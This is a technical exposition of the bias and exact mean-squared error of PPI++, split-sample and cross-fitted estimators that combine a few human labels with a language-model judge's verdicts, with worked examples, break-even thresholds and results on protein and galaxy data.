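The bias is −E[σ̂_fy v̄]/σ_f², so the next step is to multiply this expression by v̄ and average. That produces many products of three deviations, one u and two v's. If the three do not all come from the same item, at least one of them is alone in coming from its item, and the product averages zero. The products that remain contribute E[uv²] from the first part and E[uv²]/n from the second. Their difference, divided by n − 1, is E[uv²]/n. Therefore

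bias = −E[(Y − θ)(F − μ_f)²] / (nσ_f²).

Expanding the square gives the formula in Mani and colleagues:

bias = (2μ_f σ_fy − Cov(Y, F²)) / (nσ_f²).

Chaganty and colleagues had already proved that the bias of their version shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but they did not give its exact size.

For a judge that answers 0 or 1, F² is the same as F, and the formula simplifies to

bias = λ*(2μ_f − 1)/n.

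In the running example this is 0.56 × 0.56/n, or about 0.313/n. The single-sample estimate is too high by 1.6 points on average with 20 labels and by 0.8 points with 40.

The bias is zero when the judge accepts exactly half of all outputs, because the squared deviation from the mean, (F − ½)², is then always ¼, and a constant has zero covariance with any variable. In the 50-item example, a sample with four acceptances too many would then have verdicts just as variable as one with four too few. If the judge accepts fewer than half of the outputs and its verdicts correlate positively with people's, the bias is negative.

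It also vanishes when labels and predictions are jointly Gaussian. The sample covariance depends only on each item's deviation from the sample mean. These deviations are uncorrelated with the sample mean, and jointly Gaussian quantities that are uncorrelated are independent. So λ̂ carries no information about whether f̄ is too high or too low. Much of the older theory assumes Gaussian data, so the problem does not appear there.

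With 20 labels, a bias of 1.6 points adds little to the mean-squared error (MSE). Its square is about 0.00025, or about 3% of the labels-only estimator's MSE of 0.008. The bias also largely cancels when a team compares two versions of the assistant, since it is 0.313/n at a true rate of 80% and 0.308/n at 85%. It matters more when a team averages many small evaluations. Suppose a benchmark has 100 categories like the running example, each with 20 labels and its own estimated weight. Averaging across categories reduces the standard error to less than one point but leaves the upward bias of 1.6 points.

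PPI++ is biased partly because it divides the covariance of the labelled items by the variance of the pool. *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference* (van der Laan and van der Laan, 2026) instead fits a straight line to the labelled items alone, which divides by the variance of those items. With a yes-or-no judge, the slope of that line is the gap between the two acceptance rates in the sample, which averages 56 points whether the judge accepted 35 of the 50 items or 43. The bias then disappears, except for a tiny amount from samples in which the judge gives every item the same verdict and the line has no slope. For judges with finer scores, some bias can remain. The paper proves that the difference between this estimator and PPI++ becomes negligible as labels accumulate, so the choice matters mainly in samples as small as these.

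### Why splitting removes the bias

In the split-sample estimator, the weight comes from fold A and the averages from fold B. The folds contain different, independently drawn items, so the average of the product is the product of the averages:

E[θ̂_split] = E[ȳ_B] + E[λ̂_A] × E[μ_f − f̄_B] = θ + E[λ̂_A] × 0 = θ.

The cross-fitted estimator is the average of two such estimates. Each has mean θ, so their average does too. The two estimates are not independent of each other, because every item contributes to both, but the mean of a sum does not depend on that. (The variance does.)

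The proof does not require λ̂_A to be a good weight, or even right on average. The team could restrict it to values between 0 and 1, or replace it with a guess, and the estimate would stay unbiased as long as fold B had no influence on the weight. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states the condition that the weight be independent of the human labels. Strictly, the weight must also be independent of the judge's verdicts on the items used to compute the averages. If the team lowered the weight whenever those verdicts seemed generous, the estimate would be biased even though no human labels were used to choose the weight.

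If the pool is finite and the team estimates both μ_f and σ_f² from the same N verdicts, the weight and the pool average are slightly dependent. In the running example, this dependence causes a bias of about 0.313/N, which is 0.003 points for a pool of 10,000. Van der Laan and van der Laan therefore claim exact unbiasedness only when the fitting step does not use the unlabelled items.

Simulation researchers faced the same problem when estimating the multipliers for their control variates. Nelson (1990), in *Control Variate Remedies*, noted that most of the theory assumed Gaussian output and that estimators could be biased without it. He compared the proposed remedies, including splitting, analytically and in small samples. Avramidis and Wilson (1993), in *A splitting scheme for control variates*, designed a version of splitting that gives unbiased estimates of both the mean and its variance.

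### What the split costs

The split-sample estimator uses half of the labels only to estimate the weight, so with 40 labels the team averages only 20 human scores. Even if fold A gave exactly the best weight, the standard error in the running example would be 7.3 points, compared with 6.3 points for the plain average of all 40 labels. To match the plain average, the judge would have to halve the variance, which requires a correlation of at least 0.71, and a higher one once the error in the weight is included.

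An uneven split helps a little. With 10 labels for the weight and 30 for performance, a perfect weight would reduce the standard error to 6.0 points. But the estimated weight would have a standard error of 0.43 around a best value of 0.56, so the team could easily end up with a weight near 0 or 1. For a team that has paid for every label, the split-sample estimator makes little sense as a final answer. It matters mainly because it is simple enough to analyse exactly and because the cross-fitted estimator combines two of them.

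Cross-fitting restores all 40 human scores to the average, but it still estimates each weight from 20 labels instead of 40, which raises the weight's standard error from 0.21 to 0.30. The resulting increase in MSE depends on the covariance error in each fold and the dependence between the two estimates.

### More than two folds

A team can reduce this cost by using more folds. With K folds, it calculates the weight for each fold from all the labels outside that fold, adjusts each item with the weight for its fold, and averages:

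θ̂_K = the average over all n items of yᵢ + λ̂₍₋ₖ₎(μ_f − fᵢ),

where k is the fold that contains item i and λ̂₍₋ₖ₎ is the weight calculated without it. The proof of unbiasedness still works, because no item influences the weight that multiplies its own verdict. With 40 labels in the running example, the weights improve as follows:

| Folds | Labels behind each weight | Standard error of each weight |
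|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 36 | 0.22 |
| 40 | 39 | 0.21 |
| None (single-sample) | 40 | 0.21 |

Most of the improvement comes from going from two folds to five. The extreme case, with one item per fold, is called leave-one-out. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Control Variates* (2021) credits this form of splitting to Nelson's 1990 paper. Leave-one-out also avoids a random division, so every analyst with the same data would get the same estimate. On the eight items above, the weight is 0.69 when the team leaves out an item that people and the judge both accept, 0.83 when it leaves out item 3, and 0 when it leaves out item 4. The estimate is 84.2%.

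The computation is easy for an average score because each weight is a sample covariance divided by a known number. The drawback is that Mani and colleagues' derivation of the exact variance does not carry over to five folds. It is for two folds, where λ̂_A and λ̂_B come from separate items. With five folds and 40 labels, each weight is estimated from 32 labels, and any two weights share 24 of them. Van der Laan and van der Laan prove that the estimator is unbiased for any number of folds, but they do not give an exact MSE for a finite sample.

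They tested leave-one-out in simulations with yes-or-no outcomes and a judge whose scores were on the wrong scale, either mildly or severely. The number of labels ranged from 20 to 1,200, with 16 unlabelled items for each label and 1,000 repetitions per setting. Compared with fitting the line once on all the labels, leave-one-out reduced the square root of the MSE by at most 1.99% in any of the 14 settings, equivalent to reducing the MSE by about 4%. When they replaced the straight line with a flexible rising curve, leave-one-out had lower error in only one of the 14 settings.

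The reason to choose leave-one-out over the single-sample estimator is that it removes the bias, but it is unlikely to be noticeably more accurate. The case for using more than two folds is clearer. For a team that wants an unbiased estimate from a few dozen labels, five or ten folds give steadier weights than two without requiring more labels, though the error no longer has an exact formula.

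## The exact mean-squared error of the split-sample and cross-fitted estimators

Mani and colleagues derived an exact formula for how much accuracy is lost by estimating the weight with two folds. It holds for almost any distribution of labels and predictions. As far as they know, earlier work on control variates gave the variance only for Gaussian data or in the limit of many samples.

Mani and colleagues' derivation assumes that the judge is fixed before anyone looks at the labels, and that the pool is so large that the team knows μ_f and σ_f². The labelled items must be independent random draws, the averages of Y⁴ and F⁴ must be finite, as they are for any bounded score, and the target must be an average. For regression coefficients, PPI++ first reduces the variance of an average gradient, the slope of the function that the regression minimises, and then converts this into a gain for the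 coefficients. Mani and colleagues note that their result applies directly to the gradient, but that the conversion is hard to describe exactly with few labels.

### The split-sample estimator

The split-sample estimator takes its weight λ̂_A from fold A and its averages from fold B, with m = n/2 items in each. Write a = ȳ_B − θ for the error of the average label, and d = μ_f − f̄_B for the gap between the judge's average on the pool and its average on fold B. The error of the estimate is a + λ̂_A d, so

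MSE_split = E[a²] + 2E[λ̂_A a d] + E[λ̂_A² d²].

The average of a² is the variance of a plain average of m labels, σ_y²/m.

In the middle term, λ̂_A is independent of a and d because it comes from other items, so the expectation of the product is E[λ̂_A] × E[ad]. The sample covariance is unbiased, so E[λ̂_A] = σ_fy/σ_f². The averages of f and y over the same m items have covariance σ_fy/m, and d contains f̄_B with a minus sign, so E[ad] = −σ_fy/m. The middle term is therefore −2σ_fy²/(mσ_f²).

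The last term splits in the same way into E[λ̂_A²] × σ_f²/m, or E[σ̂_fy²]/(mσ_f²). The average square of an unbiased estimate is the true value squared plus the estimate's variance:

E[σ̂_fy²] = σ_fy² + E[(σ̂_fy − σ_fy)²].

This gives back half of what the middle term took away, and adds the error in the covariance. Altogether,

MSE_split = (1/m) [σ_y² − σ_fy²/σ_f² + E(σ̂_fy − σ_fy)²/σ_f²].

The first term in the brackets corresponds to the mean-squared error the team would get from the m labels without a judge. The second is the reduction in error if the team knew the best weight, and the third is the error added by estimating the covariance that determines that weight.

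The earlier formula for a wrong weight gives the same increase in relative MSE. With a large pool, a fixed weight λ adds (λ − λ*)²σ_f²/σ_y². A weight estimated from separate labels adds the average of this amount, which is the variance of the weight times σ_f²/σ_y². In the running example, a weight estimated from 20 labels has a standard error of 0.298, so the increase is 0.298² × 0.1716/0.16 ≈ 0.095.

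### The error in the covariance

To use the formula, the team needs the average squared error of a covariance estimated from m items. Call it C_m, and again write u = Y − θ and v = F − μ_f for the deviations from the true means. Then

C_m = (E[u²v²] − σ_fy²)/m + (σ_y²σ_f² + σ_fy²)/(m(m − 1)).

If the team knew both true means, it could estimate the covariance by averaging the products uv over the m items. The variance of that average is the first part of C_m, because a single product has mean σ_fy and mean square E[u²v²]. The second part is the variance added by using sample means instead of the true means. It shrinks like 1/m², so it matters only in very small folds.

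Mani and colleagues state the same result in a longer form, with covariances between powers of Y and F. Adding a constant to every label or every verdict does not change a sample covariance, so we can set both means to zero in their formula, which then simplifies to the one above.

For yes-or-no labels and verdicts, the fourth-order average E[u²v²] needs no new information. A yes-or-no label satisfies u² = σ_y² + (1 − 2θ)u, and the same holds for verdicts, so

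E[u²v²] = σ_y²σ_f² + σ_fy(1 − 2θ)(1 − 2μ_f).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* gives the covariance as θ(q₁ − μ_f), where q₁ is the share of good outputs that the judge accepts. A team that guesses θ and the judge's two error rates can therefore calculate the MSE before collecting any labels.

In the running example,

E[u²v²] = 0.02746 + 0.096 × (−0.6) × (−0.56) ≈ 0.0597.

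About 91% of this comes from the outputs that the person and the judge both reject, which are only 14% of all outputs. A fold of 20 contains 2.8 of them on average, and the estimated covariance depends heavily on whether it happens to contain one or five. With m = 20,

C₂₀ = (0.0597 − 0.0092)/20 + 0.0367/380 ≈ 0.0026.

Dividing by σ_f²σ_y² = 0.02746 gives the cost relative to the baseline, which is 0.095 as before.

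### Swapping the folds

The cross-fitted estimator averages two split-sample estimates, θ̂₁ with the weight from A and θ̂₂ with the weight from B. Each has variance MSE_split. The variance of their average is half of that, plus half of their covariance:

MSE_cross = ½ MSE_split + ½ E[(θ̂₁ − θ)(θ̂₂ − θ)].

Written out, the product in the last term is

[(ȳ_B − θ) + λ̂_A(μ_f − f̄_B)] × [(ȳ_A − θ) + λ̂_B(μ_f − f̄_A)].

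Multiplying this out gives four products, three of which average zero. The product of the two label errors averages zero because they come from separate folds. The two products of a label error and an adjustment also average zero. In (ȳ_B − θ)λ̂_B(μ_f − f̄_A), for example, μ_f − f̄_A averages zero and is independent of the other factors, which come from fold B.

The product of the two adjustments remains. Grouping its factors by fold turns it into

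[λ̂_A(μ_f − f̄_A)] × [λ̂_B(μ_f − f̄_B)].

Each bracket now uses a single fold for both the weight and the average, exactly as the single-sample estimator does. Its mean is therefore the single-sample bias with m labels, b_m. The folds are independent, so the product averages b_m², and

MSE_cross = ½ MSE_split + ½ b_m².

Mani and colleagues write this in terms of the total n:

MSE_cross = σ_y²/n − σ_fy²/(nσ_f²) + C_{n/2}/(nσ_f²) + 2(E[uv²])²/(n²σ_f⁴).

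The last term is the between-fold term. The formula uses the covariance error for n/2 labels, since each weight comes from one fold. Using the error for all n labels would understate by half how much estimating the weights adds to the mean-squared error.

The numbers from the earlier example of bias show why the two estimates tend to err in the same direction. In samples of 50 where the judge's acceptance rate was 8 points too low, the weight averaged 0.70, and in samples where it was 8 points too high, the weight averaged 0.40. Suppose, to keep things simple, that each fold is one of these two kinds with equal probability. If both folds are low, both estimates get an adjustment of +5.6 points. If both are high, both get −3.2. If one is low and the other high, the low fold's large weight multiplies the high fold's gap, giving −5.6, while the other adjustment is +3.2. The average product is

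(5.6² + 3.2² − 2 × 5.6 × 3.2)/4 = 1.44,

which is the square of the 1.2-point bias that a single-sample estimate would have in this simplified case.

Since the bias is proportional to one over the number of labels, b_m is twice b_n, and the between-fold term, ½b_m², equals 2b_n². Cross-fitting therefore removes the squared bias of the single-sample estimator, b_n², but adds twice that amount in variance. A team may still have good reasons to want an unbiased estimate, even though cross-fitting does not lower the MSE.

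### The running example

In the running example, the relative MSE at the best weight is 0.66, and PPI, which always uses a weight of 1, has 0.87. With a large pool, neither number depends on n. The table gives the exact values when the team has to estimate the weight, all relative to a plain average of the same n labels and rounded separately:

| Human labels in all, n | Cost of estimating the covariance | Between-fold term | Cross-fitted | Split-sample |
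|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 1.22 | 2.20 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 1.73 |
| 40 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.79 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 1.40 |

Each entry in the cross-fitted column is 0.66 plus the cost and the between-fold term. With 10 labels, using the judge's predictions gives an MSE 22% higher than ignoring them, even though this judge agrees with people on 86% of outputs. With 40 labels, the predictions reduce the MSE by 21%, about two thirds of the possible 34%.

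PPI does better than the cross-fitted estimator with 10 or 20 labels, but worse with 40. PPI's weight of 1 is off from the optimal weight by 0.44, which adds 0.21 to the relative MSE at every n. Estimating the weight adds 0.56 with 10 labels, 0.26 with 20, and 0.13 with 40. The running example is slightly favorable to PPI because its judge happens to be good enough for a weight of 1.

The split-sample estimator is worse than the labels-only estimator in every row. With 40 labels its relative MSE is 1.52, so the team would do better without the judge. As n grows, its relative MSE falls only towards 2 × 0.66 = 1.33, because half of the labels never enter the average.

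An uneven split doesn't change the verdict. If k labels go to the weight and n − k to the averages, the relative MSE is

(n/(n − k)) × (1 − ρ² + C_k/(σ_f²σ_y²)).

With 40 labels, k = 10 gives 1.15. The best choice, k = 9, gives 1.14, so without a swap this judge isn't worth using however the labels are divided.

Swapping the folds and averaging the two estimates cuts the MSE nearly in half, from 1.52 to 0.79, and requires only a second calculation. One would expect this reduction from averaging two independent estimates, and these two are nearly uncorrelated even though they use the same 40 items. Their correlation is b_m²/MSE_split, which is about 0.04 with 40 labels and 0.11 with 10. It is low because each item contributes its score to one estimate and its share of the weight to the other, and these two contributions are only weakly related.

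### Why large-sample theory leaves the cost out

The baseline and the gain are proportional to 1/n. Because C_{n/2} is roughly proportional to 1/n, the term C_{n/2}/(nσ_f²) is roughly proportional to 1/n². The between-fold term is exactly proportional to 1/n².

Large-sample theory multiplies the variance by n and takes the limit. The baseline and the gain survive this and the rest disappears, which leaves

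σ_y² − σ_fy²/σ_f².

This can never exceed σ_y², so the guarantee that Angelopoulos and colleagues proved for PPI++ holds in the limit, where the cost has disappeared.

Planning formulas often use the same limit. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), for example, uses the first-order variance, which contains only the baseline and the gain. In the running example, 27 labels with the judge match 40 without it under a first-order formula, and 67 match 100. Under the exact formula, a team using the cross-fitted estimator needs 34 labels to match 40 and 74 to match 100.

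The shortfall is seven labels in both cases. As shares of the MSE, the added error and the between-fold term are roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so the number of labels lost to them stays about the same. For this judge, the loss is roughly seven labels, which is small for a team with 400 labels but most of the supply for a team with 10.

A language-model judge can still help when human labels are plentiful. With 400 labels, the cross-fitted estimator in the running example has a relative MSE of 0.68, so the judge is worth about 190 extra human labels, which would matter to a team paying experts by the hour. Mani and colleagues therefore go too far when they write, in a plain-language summary of their paper, that a team with plenty of human labels would not need the language model's help.

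### Predictions unrelated to the labels

Suppose the judge's verdicts are independent of people's. The gain is zero, and so is the between-fold term. E[u²v²] is then σ_y²σ_f², and the two parts of the covariance error combine into

C_m = σ_y²σ_f²/(m − 1).

Dividing by σ_f²σ_y² leaves 1/(m − 1). With m = n/2, the cross-fitted estimator has

relative MSE = 1 + 2/(n − 2).

That is 1.25 with 10 labels, 1.11 with 20, 1.05 with 40 and 1.02 with 100. The true best weight is zero, but the estimated weight almost never is, so it brings some of the judge's noise into the estimate. The variance of the verdicts cancels out of the formula because a judge with noisier verdicts gets a proportionally smaller weight.

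This penalty is small compared with PPI's. If the judge tossed a fair coin for each output, its verdicts would have a variance of 0.25, and PPI would have a relative MSE of 1 + 0.25/0.16 = 2.56 however many labels the team had. With 40 labels, estimating the weight limits the increase in MSE from a useless judge to 5%, though the estimator cannot offset that increase.

Mani and colleagues prove the result for independent predictions, a stronger condition than zero correlation. The two conditions are equivalent for yes-or-no values but can differ for ratings. Suppose people and the judge both score each output −1, 0 or 1. They both give 0 on half of the outputs and an extreme score on the other half, where the judge's score is equally likely to match people's or be its opposite. The correlation is zero, but E[u²v²] is 0.5, compared with 0.25 under independence. This nearly doubles the excess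 of relative MSE above 1. With 40 labels, the relative MSE rises from 1.05 to 1.10.

### The single-sample estimator

The error of the single-sample estimator has the same form, a + λ̂d, but a, d and λ̂ now all come from the same n items. The weight λ̂ is no longer independent of a and d, so the averages of λ̂ad and λ̂²d² don't split into simpler factors. Since λ̂ is a sum of products of two deviations, λ̂²d² contains products of six, such as u²v⁴. The team could multiply everything out because it knows σ_f², but the formula would involve sixth-order averages that nobody could reliably guess or estimate from a few dozen labels.

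Mani and colleagues give no general formula for the exact mean-squared error of PPI++, and call the problem "far less tractable". They also cite Tillé's 2020 textbook on survey sampling, which says that the exact mean and variance of the regression estimator, the survey version of PPI++, cannot be calculated. Survey statisticians normally use approximations instead. Mozer notes that they estimate the weight as part of fitting the model and rarely discuss it as a choice.

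Gaussian data are the exception. When labels and predictions are jointly Gaussian, the sample covariance is independent of the sample means, so λ̂ is independent of a and d after all. The split-sample derivation then works without a split. E[u²v²] is σ_y²σ_f² + 2σ_fy², which simplifies the covariance error to

C_k = (σ_y²σ_f² + σ_fy²)/(k − 1).

The between-fold term is zero because there is no single-sample bias. Both estimators therefore have

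relative MSE = 1 − ρ² + (1 + ρ²)/(k − 1),

with k = n for the single-sample estimator and k = n/2 for the cross-fitted one. (In the appendix of the paper, the last lines of the proof for the cross-fitted case lose a factor of σ_f², but the stated result is correct.) Lavenberg and Welch had already found how much an estimated multiplier inflates the variance of a Gaussian control variate in 1981, as Mani and colleagues acknowledge.

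With Gaussian data, the cross-fitted estimator is always slightly worse than the single-sample one, because it estimates each weight from half as many labels and there is no bias for cross-fitting to remove. With 40 labels and the running example's correlation, the formula gives 0.70 for the single-sample estimator and 0.73 for the cross-fitted one.

The MSE can also be calculated exactly for yes-or-no data, even though they don't follow the Gaussian formula. There are only four kinds of labelled item, so one can list every possible sample by how many items of each kind it contains, and average the squared errors, weighting each by its probability. For the running example, the single-sample estimator's relative MSE, including squared bias, is 0.81 with 10 labels, 0.75 with 20, 0.71 with 40 and 0.68 with 100. These values are all lower than PPI's 0.87 and lower than the cross-fitted values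 at every n. With 10 labels, the cross-fitted value is 1.22.

The Gaussian formula comes within 0.02 of each of these single-sample values. For the cross-fitted estimator its values are too low, for example 1.00 instead of 1.22 with 10 labels.

The advantage of the single-sample estimator depends on how good the system is. Here is the relative MSE for the same judge with 40 labels and a large pool:

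| True acceptance rate θ | Best weight, known in advance | Single-sample | Cross-fitted | PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 80% | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| 95% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.11 | 2.18 |

At 50%, the team's choice of version hardly matters. At 95%, the single-sample estimator does almost as well as if the team had known the best weight, while the cross-fitted estimator does worse than an estimate from the labels alone.

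The steadier weight explains only part of this. If the team had 40 further labels and used them only to estimate the weight, the relative MSE at 95% would be 0.96, still well above 0.85. Using the same labels for both the weight and the average helps here. When 95% of answers are good, a fold of 20 contains no bad answer 36% of the time. Its covariance is then zero, so the other fold gets no adjustment, even if that fold has several bad answers and its average is far too low. In the single-sample estimator, too many bad answers in the sample lower the average but also tend to increase the covariance, so the weight is large when the average is far too low.

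This calculation covers only one kind of judge, so it doesn't prove that the single-sample estimator always has the lower MSE. But Mani and colleagues found that it also tended to have the lower MSE on real data, a set of protein measurements with predictions based on AlphaFold. They drew 50,000 samples per setting, each with fewer than 50 labels, and tried predictions ranging from the original ones to deliberately degraded versions.

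## How many labels and how much correlation are needed for a gain

When the weight in PPI++ is estimated, the judge helps only if its predictions reduce the error by more than estimating the weight adds. Papers that use PPI++ often present it as safe. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which applies PPI to automatic metrics for text, states that a suitable weight can guarantee a variance no higher than that of the human labels alone, which is true of the best weight but not always of an estimated one.

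For the split-sample estimator, the comparison is simple. Its gain is proportional to σ_fy² and its cost to C_m, the average squared error of a covariance estimated from m labels. As Mani and colleagues point out, the estimator therefore beats a plain average of the m labels in its averaging fold exactly when

C_m < σ_fy².

For a gain, the covariance has to be larger than its standard error. The cross-fitted estimator needs a slightly larger covariance because it also has the between-fold term.

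In the running example the covariance is 0.096. With 10 labels, each fold has five, the standard error is 0.109, and using the judge makes the estimate worse. With 14 labels the standard error is 0.090, below the covariance, but the between-fold term still makes the estimate worse with the judge than without it. At 16 labels the cross-fitted estimator does as well as the human labels alone.

### The rule for Gaussian data

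With Gaussian data the between-fold term is zero, and the covariance error from k labels is (σ_y²σ_f² + σ_fy²)/(k − 1). Requiring this to be less than σ_fy² and dividing both sides by σ_y²σ_f² gives

(1 + ρ²)/(k − 1) < ρ², or |ρ| > 1/√(k − 2).

As before, k is n for the single-sample estimator and n/2 for the cross-fitted one. The smallest useful correlations are:

| Human labels, n | Single-sample | Cross-fitted |
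|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

For a gain, the single-sample estimator needs more than 2 + 1/ρ² labels, and the cross-fitted estimator needs more than 4 + 2/ρ², which is twice the threshold. If the judge's correlation is 0.3, the single-sample estimator needs at least 14 labels and the cross-fitted estimator with equal folds needs at least 28.

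A judge that only just breaks even isn't worth running. With 40 labels, the single-sample estimator breaks even at a correlation of 0.16 and the cross-fitted one at 0.24, but a 10% reduction in MSE takes correlations of about 0.36 and 0.40, respectively. A judge below the break-even threshold increases the MSE only slightly. The increase is largest when the correlation is zero, where with 40 labels it is 2.6% for the single-sample estimator and 5.3% for the cross-fitted one. If the data were always Gaussian, a team with 40 labels would risk very little by using a judge of unknown quality.

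### Small pools

These thresholds assume an effectively infinite pool. For the single-sample estimator with Gaussian data and a pool of N items, Mani and colleagues derive the condition

|ρ| > 1/√(n − 2 − 8(n − 1)/(N − 1)).

A finite pool raises the break-even correlation only slightly. With 40 labels, the threshold is 0.162 for a pool of 10,000, 0.166 for a pool of 200, and 0.183 for a pool of 40. A small pool weakens the adjustment, but it reduces the gain and the added variance from estimating the weight by the same factor, 1/(1 + n/N). The threshold still rises a little because the team has to estimate the variance of the judge's verdicts from the pool, which makes the weight slightly noisier.

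Pool size therefore matters much more for the size of a gain than for whether there is one.

### Lopsided acceptance rates

Yes-or-no labels behave differently from Gaussian ones when most outputs are good. The algebra is simplest if an acceptance counts as 1 and a rejection as −1, as in the first version of the paper. This only shifts and rescales the scores, so it doesn't change the correlation or the relative MSE. An acceptance rate of 90% becomes a mean of 0.8, and a rate of 50% becomes a mean of 0.

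With μ_y as the mean label, the earlier formula for E[u²v²] becomes

E[u²v²] = σ_y²σ_f² + 4μ_yμ_fσ_fy.

Putting this into the formula for C_m, dividing by σ_y²σ_f² and multiplying by m(m − 1) turns the condition C_m < σ_fy² into

m + 4(m − 1)ρ μ_yμ_f/(σ_yσ_f) < (m² − 2)ρ².

The team can then collect the terms in ρ by defining

A = 2(m − 1)μ_fμ_y / ((m² − 2)σ_fσ_y),

and completing the square gives the break-even condition for the split-sample estimator:

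(ρ − A)² > m/(m² − 2) + A².

If people or the judge accept exactly half of the outputs, A is zero. With m = 25, the correlation must then exceed √(25/623) ≈ 0.20, close to the Gaussian threshold. If people and the judge both accept 90%, A is about 0.137, the right-hand side is about 0.059, and the correlation must exceed 0.137 + 0.243 = 0.38.

The first version of the paper prints a simpler inequality,

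√(m/(m² − 2) + A²) − |A| < |ρ|,

and describes it as sufficient for a gain. It is necessary but not sufficient, because the last step of the proof replaces |ρ − A| with the larger quantity |ρ| + |A|. The two quantities are equal when ρ and A have opposite signs. When the signs agree, as they do for a sensible judge of a good system, the simple inequality is too lenient. In the 90% example it asks for a correlation of only 0.11. A judge with a correlation of 0.2 would satisfy it easily, yet would raise the MSE by about 6%.

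The between-fold term makes matters worse for the cross-fitted estimator. The thresholds below are for people and a judge with the same acceptance rate, with 25 labels per fold:

| Acceptance rate of both | Split-sample, m = 25 | Cross-fitted, n = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 80% | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 90% | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| 95% | 0.71 | none |

The thresholds are the same for rates of 5% and 95%, and for rates of 10% and 90%, so they apply equally to a team measuring rare failures and one measuring frequent successes.

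The last entry means that when 95% of answers are good, no judge helps the cross-fitted estimator with 50 labels. Even a judge that always agrees with people would raise the MSE by 37%. The best weight for that judge is 1, but the estimated weight is the variance of the labels in one fold divided by the variance in the pool, and this ratio varies widely. A fold of 25 labels contains 1.25 bad answers on average. The weight is zero if the fold contains none and about 2.9 if it contains four.

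The single-sample estimator also has this problem. With 50 labels and the same perfect judge, its relative MSE is 1.05. A sample with six bad answers instead of the expected two or three has an average of 88%, which is 7 points too low, and gets a weight of about 2.3. The adjustment is then about 16 points, which gives an impossible estimate of 104%. PPI, with its fixed weight of 1, would have only the pool's sampling error here.

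Song and colleagues write that when predictions are nearly perfect, most versions of PPI behave similarly and consistently beat the labels alone, which is true when there are plenty of labels. But with 50 labels and an acceptance rate of 95%, a perfect judge removes the error in some versions and adds to it in others.

A real judge of a very good system usually has a low correlation as well, so the problems compound. For the judge from the running example, the next table compares the number of labels at which the cross-fitted estimator breaks even under the Gaussian rule with the exact number for yes-or-no data, with equal folds in both cases:

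| True acceptance rate θ | Correlation ρ | Labels needed, Gaussian rule | Labels needed, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.61 | 10 | 8 |
| 80% | 0.58 | 10 | 16 |
| 90% | 0.49 | 14 | 34 |
| 95% | 0.39 | 18 | 70 |

The Gaussian rule is slightly too strict at 50% but too lenient by a factor of almost four at 95%, where the team would need 70 human labels to keep the judge from making the estimate worse. The single-sample estimator performed much better with this judge in the exact calculations above.

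### Break-even in protein and galaxy data

Mani and colleagues looked for the break-even point in their AlphaFold experiment and in a matching one on galaxy data. Both datasets came from the PPI++ paper. They treated the average over each full dataset as the true value. In each draw, they used a small random set of items as the labelled sample and the rest as the pool.

To make the degraded predictions, they chose the probability of a positive prediction when the true label is positive and the probability when it is negative, then drew predictions at random with those probabilities. By changing the two probabilities, they could produce a predictor with almost any correlation. One of their degraded AlphaFold predictors had a correlation of 0.48.

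They saw three patterns as the number of labels grew. Some predictors made the estimate worse at first and better beyond a tipping point. Others made it worse throughout the range, with fewer than 50 labels, though by a shrinking amount. The rest helped from the start. The original predictions followed the first pattern in both datasets:

| Dataset | Single-sample breaks even at | Cross-fitted breaks even at |
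|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | about 10 labels | about 20 labels |
| Galaxies | about 6 labels | about 12 labels |

In both datasets the cross-fitted estimator needed twice as many labels as the split-sample estimator, the same ratio as in the Gaussian rule. The absolute numbers don't fit the rule, though. The original AlphaFold predictions have a correlation of 0.81 with the labels, for which the rule gives 4 labels for the split-sample estimator and 8 for the cross-fitted one. The actual numbers were about two and a half times as large.

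Imbalanced labels may be the reason, since the true labels in the experiment are binary. If the predictions were also binary and about 14% of both were positive, the exact formula would put the cross-fitted break-even for a correlation of 0.81 at 20 labels. In the experiment, a predictor with that correlation, far better than the judge in the running example, did not help the cross-fitted estimator until there were 20 labels. With 10 labels, the Gaussian rule would have predicted a gain on these data, but the result was a loss.

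The single-sample estimator often had the lower MSE, but Mani and colleagues also found that its confidence intervals contained the true value less often than they should.

### Choosing an estimator before labelling

With yes-or-no data, a team can guess the acceptance rate and the judge's two error rates, then calculate which estimator should do best before paying for any labels. Mani and colleagues map the best estimator for each combination of assumed judge accuracies.

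The table below compares the labels-only estimator, PPI with its fixed weight of 1, and the cross-fitted estimator for 40 labels, a large pool and a true acceptance rate of 80%. Each cell gives the estimator with the lowest MSE and its relative MSE.

| Good outputs accepted | 30% of bad outputs rejected | 50% rejected | 70% rejected | 90% rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Labels only, 1.00 | Labels only, 1.00 | Cross-fitted, 0.95 | Cross-fitted, 0.82 |
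| 80% | Labels only, 1.00 | Labels only, 1.00 | Cross-fitted, 0.89 | Cross-fitted, 0.72 |
| 90% | Labels only, 1.00 | Cross-fitted, 0.95 | Cross-fitted, 0.79 | Cross-fitted, 0.59 |
| 95% | Labels only, 1.00 | PPI, 0.85 | PPI, 0.62 | PPI, 0.37 |

A judge that rejects only 30% of bad outputs is not worth using in any row, even if it accepts 95% of good outputs and so agrees with people on 82% of all outputs. Language-model judges that are too lenient belong in this column.

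PPI does best in the bottom row because its weight is fixed at 1 and doesn't have to be estimated. For a judge that accepts 95% of good outputs and rejects 90% of bad ones, the best weight is 0.79, which is not far from 1. PPI's relative MSE is 0.37, compared with 0.49 for the cross-fitted estimator. With 400 labels, the estimated weight would be accurate enough for the cross-fitted estimator to do better than PPI, with a relative MSE of 0.34. As in the running example, having fewer labels favours PPI.

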